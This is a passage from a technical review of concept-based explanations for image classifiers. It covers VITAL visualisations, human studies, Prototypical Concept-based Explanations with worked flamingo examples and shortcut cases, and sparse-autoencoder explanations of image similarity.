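VITAL's pictures contain fewer repeated patterns because too many copies of a feature would produce more high activations than the photographs contain, which would raise the loss. An ordinary method that maximises a channel's average activation can raise that average by filling the image with copies of the same eye. However, VITAL's target does not record position, so the method can also lose an object's spatial structure. The supplement to *VITAL* shows a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, and people found complex scenes such as an ambulance hard to interpret.

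Matching photographs also brings back the problem of correlated backgrounds. If the reference photographs for a "beak" neuron often contain grass, matching their activations will put grass into the picture. For neurons and concepts, VITAL therefore traces relevance to the target back through the layers, weights each activation by its relevance, and matches the weighted activations. When the researchers tried this on the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture showed mainly the cap and lost the stem. They note that a whole mushroom is easier for people to recognise, but the cap seems closer to what the model uses.

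Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 29.9% for the next best method, 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. They also asked 58 people to rate how well a class picture fitted a given word and how well a neuron's picture fitted the photographs that activate that neuron most, and then to describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

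VITAL's pictures are thus much easier to recognise than those of the earlier methods. But some of the tests favour a method that copies from photographs, since the second task asked people to compare the picture with the same kind of photographs that VITAL had used to make it. The study also compared synthetic pictures with one another, so it does not show whether a VITAL picture adds anything for a viewer who already has the photographs.

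The dependence on references can be hard to notice. When the researchers corrupted the reference images, CLIP's recognition rate for the synthetic images fell to 47.3% in the worst case, while the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the right class. Checking the synthetic images only with the ResNet-50, the model they were meant to explain, would not have revealed the problem.

### Later evidence on photographs and combined displays

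Highlighting is another way to deal with the irrelevant parts of a photograph. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a classifier that computes its scores from the concepts of a sparse autoencoder and can trace each concept's activation exactly to the pixels. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most activated a concept, with or without the responsible pixels highlighted, and asked them to rate how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. The study covered 100 concepts from early layers and 100 from late ones.

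Highlighting raised the ratings by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts, and by less for late-layer ones. The largest gains were for simple patterns that are hard to spot in a whole photograph. Ratings rose by 2.5 points for an upward-facing curve and by 3 for a concept for backgrounds.

Highlighting plausibly helps most with small patterns, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The published plot covers only concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or lower without highlighting. The researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, so each version of a concept had only about four raters. Some concepts would have scored low by chance, and another group would have rated them higher even without highlighting. The ratings also measure whether people feel they understand a concept, which earlier studies of crops found to be a poor guide to whether they do.

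Colin and colleagues' main experiment measured performance instead. For each concept, participants saw one synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the concept, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the concept to be active, or described the concept in words. Participants had no answer options to choose from, so they could not succeed by ruling out wrong ones, which was the flaw of the older task.

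The click score accounts for the fact that some concepts cover much more of an image than others. A click at a point with average activation gets 50, and a click at the strongest point gets 100. If the average lies at the 60th percentile of the heatmap and the participant clicks at the 90th, the score is 50 + 50 × (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 87.5.

The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people and compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images only. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections for use in many tasks. In the table, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were, and confidence is on a five-point scale.

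| Model | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All six models scored well above 50, so people can learn something about extracted concepts from such a display. But the four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size. Confidence was again misleading, since people felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. Interpretability showed no correlation with performance on other tasks, although six models are too few to rule one out. Concepts tended to be easier to understand in models where they were active in small, compact regions.

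Every participant saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the scores do not show whether the synthetic image contributed anything. The mixed condition from 2021 is still the best direct evidence of its contribution, despite that condition's limitations.

### How both kinds of picture can mislead

A synthetic image may not represent anything the classifier normally processes. Görgün and colleagues used MACO to generate an image for each class of a ResNet-50, and the network assigned only 29.4% of these images to the intended class. It classified the "Maltese dog" image as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" ranked second. Görgün and colleagues developed a competing method, so their figures warrant some caution. Still, an image made to represent a class is of doubtful value if the classifier assigns it to a different class.

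Photographs do not have this problem, but those that activate a concept most strongly are extreme cases. Borowski and colleagues took their photographs from a set of 50,000, so nine photographs make up less than 0.02% of the set. They mention the worry that maximally activating images leave out features that produce, say, 70% of the maximal activation. Suppose the nine strongest photographs for a concept all show open lakes. We would probably call the concept "water", even if it also responded at half strength to wet sand and blue sky.

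Adding a synthetic image would not correct this mistake, because such images are usually optimised for maximum activation too. VITAL would not correct it either if its references were the patches with the highest activation. The tests have a similar bias. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to judge photographs from the two ends of the activation range, and Zimmermann and colleagues started from photographs with very high activations. High accuracy therefore shows that people recognise strong cases of a concept, but it is little evidence that they recognise weaker ones.

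Showing only average photographs would not work, since Colin and colleagues chose photographs from the middle of the ranking because they reveal so little. It might be better to show a few photographs that activate the concept at full strength, a few at half and a few at a quarter. If the strongest showed lakes and the weaker ones showed wet sand, the viewer would at least see that "water" was too narrow a name.

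## Prototypical Concept-based Explanations: comparing a prediction with its class

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) compares the mixture of concepts behind one prediction with the mixtures that the same classifier used for training images of the predicted class. This comparison can show how much the classifier normally relies on water to recognise a flamingo, which pictures of "water", natural or synthetic, do not show. Dreyer and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at a workshop in 2024.

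### How PCX builds class prototypes

PCX leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs a preparatory pass over the training images. For each class, the steps are:

1. Run the training images of the class through the classifier and pick a layer.
2. For each image, compute how relevant every concept in that layer was to the class score. The resulting list of numbers, ν, is the image's relevance vector.
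3. Divide each vector by the sum of its absolute values, so that the entries become shares.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors.
5. Take the mean of each Gaussian as a class prototype, and show the training image whose vector is closest to that mean.

Dreyer and colleagues treat every neuron as a concept. They compute each neuron's relevance with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions.

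A Gaussian describes a cloud of points that is densest at its mean μ. Its covariance matrix C records how widely each concept's share varies and which shares rise or fall together. For n concepts, the density of Gaussian i of class k is

pₖᵢ(ν) = exp(−½ (ν − μₖᵢ)ᵀ Cₖᵢ⁻¹ (ν − μₖᵢ)) / √((2π)ⁿ det Cₖᵢ),

and the density of the whole class is a weighted sum of its Gaussians,

pₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λₖᵢ pₖᵢ(ν),

where the weights λₖᵢ are not negative and add up to one. Several Gaussians are useful because wading and flying flamingos, for example, can then have separate prototypes instead of a shared average.

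For a new photograph, PCX computes three things from its relevance vector. The log-likelihood,

Lₖ(ν) = log pₖ(ν),

measures how usual the mixture is for class k. It has no natural zero point, so one has to compare it with the values for the training images of the class and choose a cut-off. The assignment rule,

ρ*(ν) = argmaxₖ,ᵢ log pₖᵢ(ν),

picks the prototype under which the vector is most likely. It searches the prototypes of all classes and ignores the weights λ, so a prototype that covers few training images does not lose out for being rare. Finally, the difference

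Δ = ν − μ

shows where the photograph departs from that prototype. The classifier has overused a concept with a large positive entry and underused one with a large negative entry. This also brings out concepts that are missing from the photograph, which an ordinary list of its most relevant concepts would omit.

### The flamingo against two prototypes

The flamingo from the earlier tables has the relevance vector (0.40, 0.10, 0.50). Suppose the class has one prototype, A, in which red plumage matters as much as feathers. Later we add a second prototype, B, for pale birds in shallow water. The numbers are again invented.

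| | feather | red plumage | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, ν | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prototype A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Difference from A | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Prototype B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Difference from B | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Against A, the classifier underused red and overused water. To judge whether these differences are large, we need to know how much the shares usually vary. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.10 and varies independently of the others. The term (ν − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(ν − μ) in the density is then a squared distance, measured in standard deviations:

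- from A: 0² + (−3)² + 3² = 18
- from B: 0.5² + (−1)² + 0.5² = 1.5

For three independent concepts, the average squared distance within a Gaussian is 3. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 members of A's group would be as far from its mean as this photograph, whereas about two thirds of B's group would be further from theirs than 1.5. If A is the only prototype, the log-likelihood for "flamingo" is −4.85. If we add B and give both the same weight, it rises to 2.71. (A density can exceed one, so its logarithm can be positive.)

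The photograph and the classifier are the same in both cases, so whether the prediction looks unusual depends on the prototypes, which depend on the training images and the number of Gaussians fitted.

The squared distance of 18 from A assumes that the shares of red and water vary independently, but in many flamingo photographs water's share probably rises as red's falls. If their correlation within A's group were −0.8, the squared distance would fall to 10. Red and water would each contribute 25, but their combination would subtract 40 because a low share of red is expected to accompany a high share of water in this group. Dreyer and colleagues suggest inspecting these pair terms to find unusual combinations of concepts, which Δ alone does not show.

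In their flamingo example, Dreyer and colleagues report differences of +0.3 percentage points for feathers, −3.0 for red and +2.0 for water. These differences are small because the remaining relevance is spread over many other neurons. The likelihood was slightly lower than usual, but the researchers considered the prediction ordinary because it was close to a prototype for flamingos standing in water.

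Because PCX compares shares, a concept can appear "underused" even when it contributed no less to the score. The flamingo's original contributions were 4, 1 and 5. If the water contribution doubled to 10 and the others stayed the same, the shares would become 0.27, 0.07 and 0.67. Feathers and red would both appear to have declined, although their contributions had not changed. Shares also do not reflect the overall strength of the evidence, since halving every contribution leaves them unchanged.

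### Relevance compared with activation

One could fit the same mixtures to activations, which are easier to compute. Dreyer and colleagues argue that relevance is better because it filters out concepts that are present but do not affect the class score. They tested this on ImageNet with the convolutional networks VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged the results over many layers.

The coverage test used eight prototypes computed from eight related classes, such as eight kinds of terrier, and measured how often held-out images went to the correct one. Guessing would give 12.5%. The outlier detection test added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well the likelihood separated them from the first eight. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random outlier looks more unusual than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%. The table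 shows the lowest and highest results among the three networks.

| Test | Relevance (LRP) | Activation (maximum) | Activation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4–71.3 | 27.5–39.5 | 24.8–41.6 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9–82.8 | 54.3–57.7 | 55.8–60.8 |
| Faithfulness | 7.4–14.2 | 6.3–12.5 | 5.9–13.1 |
| Stability | 90.6–96.1 | 99.1–99.3 | 92.8–98.8 |
| Sparseness | 36.6–37.1 | 4.9–9.8 | 11.4–24.0 |

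Relevance clearly did better on coverage and outlier detection, but the coverage test may favour it. A relevance vector already reflects the weights of one class, which should make it easier to tell a Norfolk terrier from an Irish terrier. The test is a weaker measure of whether PCX can separate different ways of recognising the same class, which is what the prototypes are for.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed concepts in order of their relevance to the nearest prototype and recorded how the class score fell. Relevance performed slightly better in all three networks. This is a deletion test, so Kumar and Ahuja's objection applies, especially because the averages include earlier layers.

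Activations did better on stability, which measures how similar the prototypes remain when fitted to different subsets of the training images. This may be less of an advantage than it appears, because the low sparseness scores show that the activation prototypes had similar values for all concepts. Prototypes this close to uniform resemble each other whatever the data, and they are not very informative.

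Relevance can be calculated more simply than with LRP by multiplying each activation by its gradient. This method almost matched LRP on the VGG-16 and the ResNet-18, but on the EfficientNet-B0 its coverage was only 50.8%, compared with 71.3% for LRP.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

With a single prototype, the ImageNet class "fireboat" appears as boats spraying a little water. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted two and then four prototypes, they obtained separate ones for boats with and without fountains. Additional prototypes split "space shuttle" into launches, landings and shuttles on display in halls. Eight prototypes for "hen" distinguished brown, white and black birds.

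Using more prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection, and made each prototype sparser but less stable. Faithfulness barely changed when the researchers measured it by removing all concepts one after another, but it improved when they removed only the most relevant 10%. This may be because a specific prototype better identifies the few most important concepts for a photograph, while a general one better ranks the rest.

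A Gaussian mixture has some advantage over k-means, the simpler clustering method that ACE uses for its segments. On the EfficientNet-B0, outlier detection rose from 77.6 with k-means to 82.8 with the mixture, but the gain was only about two points on the other two networks. Most of the gain came from the covariances, which help particularly when there are few prototypes, because a single wide, tilted Gaussian can cover images that would otherwise need several centres.

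PCX users have to choose the number of prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues leave an automatic choice to future work. This choice matters because one extra prototype can turn a clear outlier into an ordinary prediction, as in the flamingo example. Anyone who uses PCX to issue warnings therefore also decides which predictions deserve one when they set the number.

### Detecting images from outside the training data

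A low likelihood can also mean that an image belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. To test this, Dreyer and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from unrelated collections, such as scenes and textures. They used classifiers trained on CUB-200 (200 bird species), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of very small images) and ImageNet.

The table compares PCX with three existing detectors by their average AUC over the three networks and four unrelated collections. MSP uses the probability of the predicted class, Energy combines the scores of all classes into one number, and Mahalanobis measures how far the activations are from typical ones.

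| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, plain distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| MSP | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX was best on the CUB-200 birds, and Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of PCX's lead over Energy on the birds comes from one network, the EfficientNet-B0, with which Energy scored only 47.7 on scenes and 63.9 on textures. Without that network, the averages would be about 98.5 for PCX and 95.7 for Energy. Mahalanobis had some very bad results, such as 16.9 for the VGG-16 on scenes, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that the method failed there.

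PCX seems to be competitive with dedicated detectors while also showing which concepts made an image look unusual or normal. But the researchers fitted only one Gaussian per class for this test, and only for the first 50 ImageNet classes, so the results do not show whether multiple prototypes help. Telling a bird from a texture is also much easier than noticing an odd photograph of a bird. In the earlier test with outliers from the same animal family, the AUC was between 70.9 and 82.8, although those figures are averages over all layers and this test used only the last convolutional layer.

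### Typical predictions that rely on a shortcut

Dreyer and colleagues' most instructive case is the ImageNet class "carton". The most relevant concept in the prototype they fitted for a VGG-16 was a grey watermark with Chinese characters running across the whole image. Many training photographs of cartons carry this watermark, and the network had learned to use it as evidence. A new photograph with the watermark would match the prototype well, so PCX would treat the prediction as ordinary.

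The same class contained a group of photographs of cats sitting in cartons. The network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton" and assigned the class a high probability. With one prototype, these photographs formed a cluster of outliers. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the group received its own prototype. Photographs of cats in cartons then counted as typical of the class, although the network's reasoning had not improved.

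In a third case, from the test with unrelated images, a VGG-16 classified a blurry scene as a "Windsor tie", and PCX failed to recognise it as foreign. The explanation showed that this happened because a concept for blur supplied between 10% and 15% of the relevance both in this image and in one of the prototypes for the class. Many of the training photographs of ties have a low resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

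For the ambulance class, by contrast, the VGG-16's use of blur did count as unusual. The network correctly recognised a blurry ambulance, but the closest prototype was a sharp picture of an ambulance, so blur appeared as an overused concept and the prediction as an outlier. Blur is no better evidence for a tie than for an ambulance. The PCX results differ only because blurry images were common in the tie class and not in the ambulance class.

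PCX measures how much a prediction differs from the classifier's usual use of concepts, but not whether that use is sound. A typical prediction can therefore rest on a shortcut, and an unusual one can be correct. For example, the network correctly classified an ostrich behind a fence, even though the prediction was an outlier because the fence had high relevance and concepts for the shape of the head were missing.

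The researchers propose inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers. Once someone has checked a prototype, new predictions that fall close to it need less attention. This seems sensible for a classifier with a few classes, but with eight prototypes for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, someone would have to check 8,000 prototypes.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes a related display, the strategic cluster graph, which also places images close together if the same concepts were important for them. It also measures each concept's reliability, meaning how likely the concept is to lead to a correct prediction. A similar measure might be useful in PCX, but it would not have exposed the carton watermark if the test images also had it.

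The training photographs are important for this kind of inspection because they can reveal errors that the concept names hide. One of the prototypes for "tiger cat" showed tigers, which had entered the class through a mix-up of names. It was the closest prototype when a ResNet-18 correctly classified a tiger cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket. In the explanation, the network had overused a cat-like concept, which makes little sense for a cat until one sees that it is being compared with a tiger.

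### Medical images with known artefacts

The ImageNet shortcuts were found by chance, so they do not show how many shortcuts PCX misses. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, because they inserted artefacts into medical training data and then looked for them with several methods, including PCX.

In one experiment, static noise was added to half of the heart recordings for one condition. These are time series rather than images, but the method is the same. A search for outliers did not single out the affected recordings, because the network used the noise too often for this to be unusual. PCX showed the use of noise as a prototype that covered 50% of the test data, exactly the proportion with added noise. This supports the advice to examine typical predictions as well as outliers.

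PCX also found a timestamp that the researchers had added to 10% of the endoscopy images labelled as diseased. A ResNet-50 had a prototype that clearly focused on the timestamp. But when they trained a vision transformer on these images, none of its prototypes did, and medically valid features dominated. The transformer had still learned the shortcut, although PCX alone gave little reason to suspect this. Its accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 42% when all test images carried the timestamp.

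Pacemakers in chest X-rays caused a different problem. They are more common in patients with an enlarged heart, and a VGG-16 trained to detect this condition had a neuron that seemed to respond to them. The neuron was highly relevant in all the prototypes for the class, so no single one stood out as the pacemaker prototype. A concept that the classifier uses everywhere also produces a small Δ for almost every image, so it is easy to miss when focusing on differences.

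In the endoscopy images without inserted artefacts, the reference photographs were more informative than the concept visualisations. For one prototype of the healthy class, all the representative images showed an insertion tube, but none of the concepts displayed for it related to tubes. The photographs show only that the images have a tube in common, not that the network uses it. Pahde and colleagues found evidence that it does by grouping the network's neurons, some of which responded to the tube.

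### Limits of the method and a later extension

Estimating a covariance matrix requires a lot of data. The last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 has 512 neurons, so a full matrix has 131,328 different entries, while CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few images. It may then be safer to ignore the covariances and use the plain distance to the prototype, which did only 0.9 points worse on CUB-200. On CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images, including the covariances improved the result by 6.3 points.

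It is also unclear which concepts to use. Single neurons can be hard to name. One neuron that mattered for "carton" responds to spider webs and other thin lines, and the researchers think that the writing on the boxes or the watermark activates it too. A viewer who reads "spider web: overused" would be misled. The directions from a matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder may be easier to name, and PCX works with them in principle. But a prediction could then look typical because no concept covers the part that makes it unusual.

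*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, March 2026) extended PCX beyond classification, to a network that marks flooded areas in drone images and another that detects cars in them. The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training samples, and its relevance vector pointed almost exactly away from the class average (cosine similarity −0.98). The researchers propose warning users whenever a detection falls into this group. This is a good use of a prototype because it treats a pattern as suspect even though it is common.

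Heydari and colleagues also describe a roof window that the network mistook for a white car. The concept "white vehicle side windows" was much more relevant than in the closest prototype, and PCX marked the detection as an outlier. The comparison can thus expose a mistake and suggest a reason for it. But they do not report how many of the detector's errors PCX would catch or how many correct detections it would flag, and judging PCX as a warning system requires both figures. The detector made enough errors to test this (its F1 score for cars, which combines missed cars and false detections, was 0.571).

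There is even less evidence about the intended users of these explanations. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where researchers developed PCX, claims that the method takes significantly less human effort than studying explanations one at a time. This is plausible for someone auditing a class, because reading eight prototypes is quicker than reading a thousand separate explanations. But neither the original paper nor the 2026 extension reports a user study. It remains to be tested whether viewers understand that an "underused" concept has a smaller share and is not necessarily weaker evidence, and whether they would trust a prediction about a watermarked carton more after learning that the prediction is typical.

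## Nearest neighbours explained by shared concepts

The nearest neighbour of a photograph shows that a model represents two images alike, but not what makes them alike. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on training image models to produce sparse embeddings, compares the neighbours of a photograph of a cat with a laptop under several models. Ordinary models returned a mixture of cats and laptops, most of the sparse ones returned mainly cats, and an extremely sparse one returned almost only laptops. The extremely sparse model could still represent the cat, since it consistently returned cats when the researchers cropped the photograph to the cat alone.

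Cropping helps only if someone already suspects which part of the image matters, and it cannot separate two properties of the same object, such as colour and shape. A more systematic approach is to write the two images' embeddings as sums of concepts and calculate how much each concept adds to their similarity. In most recent work, the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

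A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on the embeddings of a larger model and leave the larger model unchanged. For an embedding a, it works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned offset b.
2. Multiply the result by a table of learned weights W, the encoder, to get one number per concept.
3. Set negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU) and keep only a fixed number of the largest values (TopK). These are the coefficients u.
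4. Multiply each concept direction by its coefficient, add up the results and add b again.

In symbols,

u = TopK(ReLU(W(a − b))), â = b + Σ uₖ vₖ,

and training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the error ‖a − â‖² small. If the encoder produces 3, −1, 0.4 and 2 for four concepts and the autoencoder keeps two values, the coefficients are 3, 0, 0 and 2. The third concept was weakly present, but it disappears from the explanation.

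The hidden layer is from twice to over 100 times as long as the embedding, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. Unlike the non-negative factorisation in ICE and CRAFT, the autoencoder accepts embeddings with negative numbers. Researchers also usually train one autoencoder on images of all kinds, whereas ICE and CRAFT extract separate concepts for each class. We need shared concepts to compare an image with its neighbours concept by concept, because a neighbour can come from any class.

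Autoencoders differ in how they limit the number of active concepts. An older design adds a penalty, λ Σ uₖ, to the error, which makes the coefficients systematically too small. If a direction of length 1 would rebuild an embedding perfectly with a coefficient of 2, and λ is 0.4, the total is lowest when the coefficient is 1.8. Fixing the number of active concepts avoids this shrinkage, but it allows an image of a blank wall as many concepts as one of a crowded street. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) therefore uses a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each embedding several times, first with a few of the strongest concepts and then with more and more.

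In one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' main sparse autoencoders for CLIP, an image activates around 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts on average, so the explanations are less sparse than the name suggests. They named a concept only if its direction closely matched CLIP's embedding of a common single word, and the match was at least twice as good as the next best word. Only 140 of the 6,144 concepts passed. The rest may still represent something, since many visual patterns have no one-word name, but a viewer has to work out their meaning from exemplars.

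A small reconstruction error does not show that the concepts are meaningful either. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, also trained autoencoders on an untrained network with random weights. The best of them accounted for 91.5% of the variation in the network's embeddings, compared with 89.0% to 94.1% for the trained version. But the concepts from the random network were of little use for recognising anatomy.

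### Removing one concept at a time

In their July 2026 paper on image similarity, Roberts and colleagues measure the importance of a concept by removing it. They subtract the concept from the first image's embedding and record how far the similarity falls, do the same with the second image, and add the two drops. If f is the similarity measure, and a and a′ are the embeddings, the importance of concept k is

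eₖ = [f(a, a′) − f(a − uₖvₖ, a′)] + [f(a, a′) − f(a, a′ − u′ₖvₖ)].

In the simplest case, the similarity measure is the dot product and the concepts are orthonormal, meaning that their directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The dot product is then the sum of the products uₖu′ₖ. Removing concept k from either image takes uₖu′ₖ out of this sum, so the importance of the concept is 2uₖu′ₖ.

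We can compare the flamingo, whose coefficients are 2 for feathers, 1 for red plumage and 2 for water, with two invented training images. Neighbour A is a redder bird on dry land, and neighbour B is a pale bird in a lake.

| | feather | red plumage | water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, coefficients | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| Neighbour A, coefficients | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Importance for flamingo and A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
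| Neighbour B, coefficients | 1 | 0 | 3 | |
| Importance for flamingo and B | 4 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

The similarity is 6 for A and 8 for B, so B is the nearer neighbour. Feathers and red plumage each add 2 more points to A's similarity than to B's, but water adds 6 more to B's. A reader could not tell from the photograph of B alone that water made the difference, because the photograph also contains a bird with feathers.

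The importances add up to twice the similarity. Roberts and colleagues prove that this holds for the dot product if the concepts rebuild both embeddings perfectly, even when the directions overlap. It does not hold for cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings. Their experiments mostly use cosine similarity. For the flamingo and A, it is 0.71, and the importances are 0.76, 0.25 and −0.24, which add up to 0.77, not 1.41. Water now has a negative value because the flamingo would resemble A more closely without it. Cosine importances can show which concepts make two images less similar, but a viewer can't read them as shares of the similarity.

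Overlapping directions also complicate these explanations. Roberts and colleagues describe two collages, one with a truck and the other with a car. Removing the "truck" concept made the collages less similar even though only one contained a truck, because trucks and cars share parts such as wheels and windows. Smaller, more specific concepts should reduce this problem, but the researchers acknowledge that choosing the number of concepts is difficult.

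### What explains the similarity may not explain the prediction

Suppose the classifier gives water no weight when it scores the class "flamingo". The embeddings stay the same, so B is still the nearest neighbour, mainly because of water, but water no longer helps explain the prediction. With the earlier class weights of 2 for feathers and 1 for red plumage, the three concepts contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the flamingo's score, 4, 2 and 0 to A's, and 2, 0 and 0 to B's. A is therefore the closer match on the concepts the classifier uses.

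Concepts shared with a neighbour explain why the two images are similar, but not necessarily why the classifier chose the label. A viewer who sees the label "flamingo", neighbour B and the word "water" will probably conclude that the lake led to the label, although it only explains the similarity. In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection to example-based explanations in general, which is that nothing guarantees that the classifier reached its decisions on the input and the example in the same way. The problem does not arise for classifiers that decide by comparing the input with its neighbours.

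One remedy would be to choose neighbours by concept contributions to the class score instead of concept coefficients. PCX does something similar when it looks for the training image nearest to a prototype. The neighbour would then depend on the class, which is a disadvantage in an image search but seems right for explaining a prediction.

Testing whether a concept affects a prediction requires changing the concept and checking whether the classifier's output changes. A list of the concepts that an image shares with its nearest neighbours isn't enough to establish this. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran such a test on a one-layer network that used CLIP embeddings to classify faces as male or female. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the output towards male, and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards female.

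Roberts and colleagues have image search in mind, where the similarity is the output and a user wants to know why the system returned a particular picture. They do not claim to explain a classifier.

### Tests of the removal method

Natural photographs rarely come with a complete list of their concepts, so Roberts and colleagues built collages of four small pictures from CIFAR-10 and treated its ten classes as the concepts. They used six models (DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP, a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer). When they removed shared concepts from one collage in a pair, the pair's cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on how many pictures differed.

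They then checked whether removing a concept from an embedding produces one that the model could plausibly have computed for a real image. They compared this with hiding the concept in the picture itself, for example with a black square or heavy blur. One of their two scores measures how far the changed embeddings lie from the nearest original ones. Removing the concept from the embedding did better than every way of hiding it in the picture, for all six models. With DINOv2, removal scored 0.65, while blur, the best alternative, scored 1.06.

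The same held on photographs of clothes, but only with about 200 concepts or more. Using more concepts makes each one smaller, and removing a small concept hardly changes the embedding, so some of the advantage may come from making a smaller change. This objection is weaker for the collages, where removal and masking both targeted one whole picture.

The researchers also tested whether the importances can be used to predict the similarity. They drew 3,000 random pairs of images, computed the importance of 1,500 concepts for each, and fitted a linear regression on 80% of the pairs to predict the similarity of the rest. The regression explained 94% of the variation (R²) in cosine similarity and 87% in Euclidean distance. The figures were 73% and 82% when importances were computed by blurring the picture, and 74% and 63% with a gradient method.

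With 2,000 concepts, the method's predictions were far worse than always guessing the average. The regression is probably more responsible for this than the explanation, because it had to fit 2,000 weights to only 2,400 training pairs. But the regression also weakens the successful result, because it chooses a weight for every concept, and a viewer looking at a bar chart of importances does not know these weights. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to tests that ignore what the explanation displays applies here too. For the dot product, a more direct test would add up the displayed importances and compare half the total with the actual similarity.

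### From one pair to groups and similar pairs

The removal method shows each important concept as a bar with a few example crops and a heatmap of where it appears in the query image. When DINOv3 matched a striped shirt with a striped blouse, the most important concept was active on stripes, followed by others for necklines and shirt patterns. One of the top five seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background. A shopper looking for similar clothes would not care about this contrast, and would have no reason to suspect from the two photographs alone that it affected the search.

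To explain a group of images, Roberts and colleagues average the importances over all pairs within the group, or over all pairs of a query and a group member. For a query showing a long-sleeved striped shirt, one group was similar because of necklines, contrast and stripes, and a random sample from it showed striped T-shirts. A group of dissimilar images differed from the query in two concepts, a striped long-sleeved shirt and a T-shirt with a print in the middle, and the group did contain printed T-shirts. The examples are plausible, but the researchers chose the groups and named the concepts themselves.

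They also propose a new task, exemplar retrieval, which finds other pairs that are alike for the same reason as a given pair. The method represents each pair as a list of concept importances and ranks other pairs by the dot product of their lists with the given pair's list.

The flamingo and neighbour B have the list (4, 0, 12) and a similarity of 8. Suppose two ducks on a pond have the list (2, 0, 12) and a similarity of 7, and two parrots have (8, 8, 0) and a similarity of 8. A search for pairs with the same similarity would return the parrots. Exemplar retrieval ranks the ducks higher, with a score of 4 × 2 + 12 × 12 = 152 against 32 for the parrots. For a viewer unsure what B and the flamingo have in common, the ducks make water a much more likely answer. A single neighbour cannot provide this evidence, and concept exemplars provide it for only one concept at a time.

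A weakness of this ranking is that a pair with the list (20, 0, 10) would score 200 and come before the ducks, although it is alike mainly because of feathers. Dividing by the length of each list would correct this. Roberts and colleagues show results for four pairs of garments. Their method found matching stripes, dark colours, necklines and sleeves, which a search by similarity score often missed. They report no success rate and leave user studies of similarity explanations to future work.

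### Changing what counts as similar

The removal method had a predecessor. In April 2026, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, introduced CSIM (Conceptual Similarity), which compares the coefficients of two images instead of their embeddings:

CSIM = Σ uₖu′ₖ / (‖u‖ ‖u′‖).

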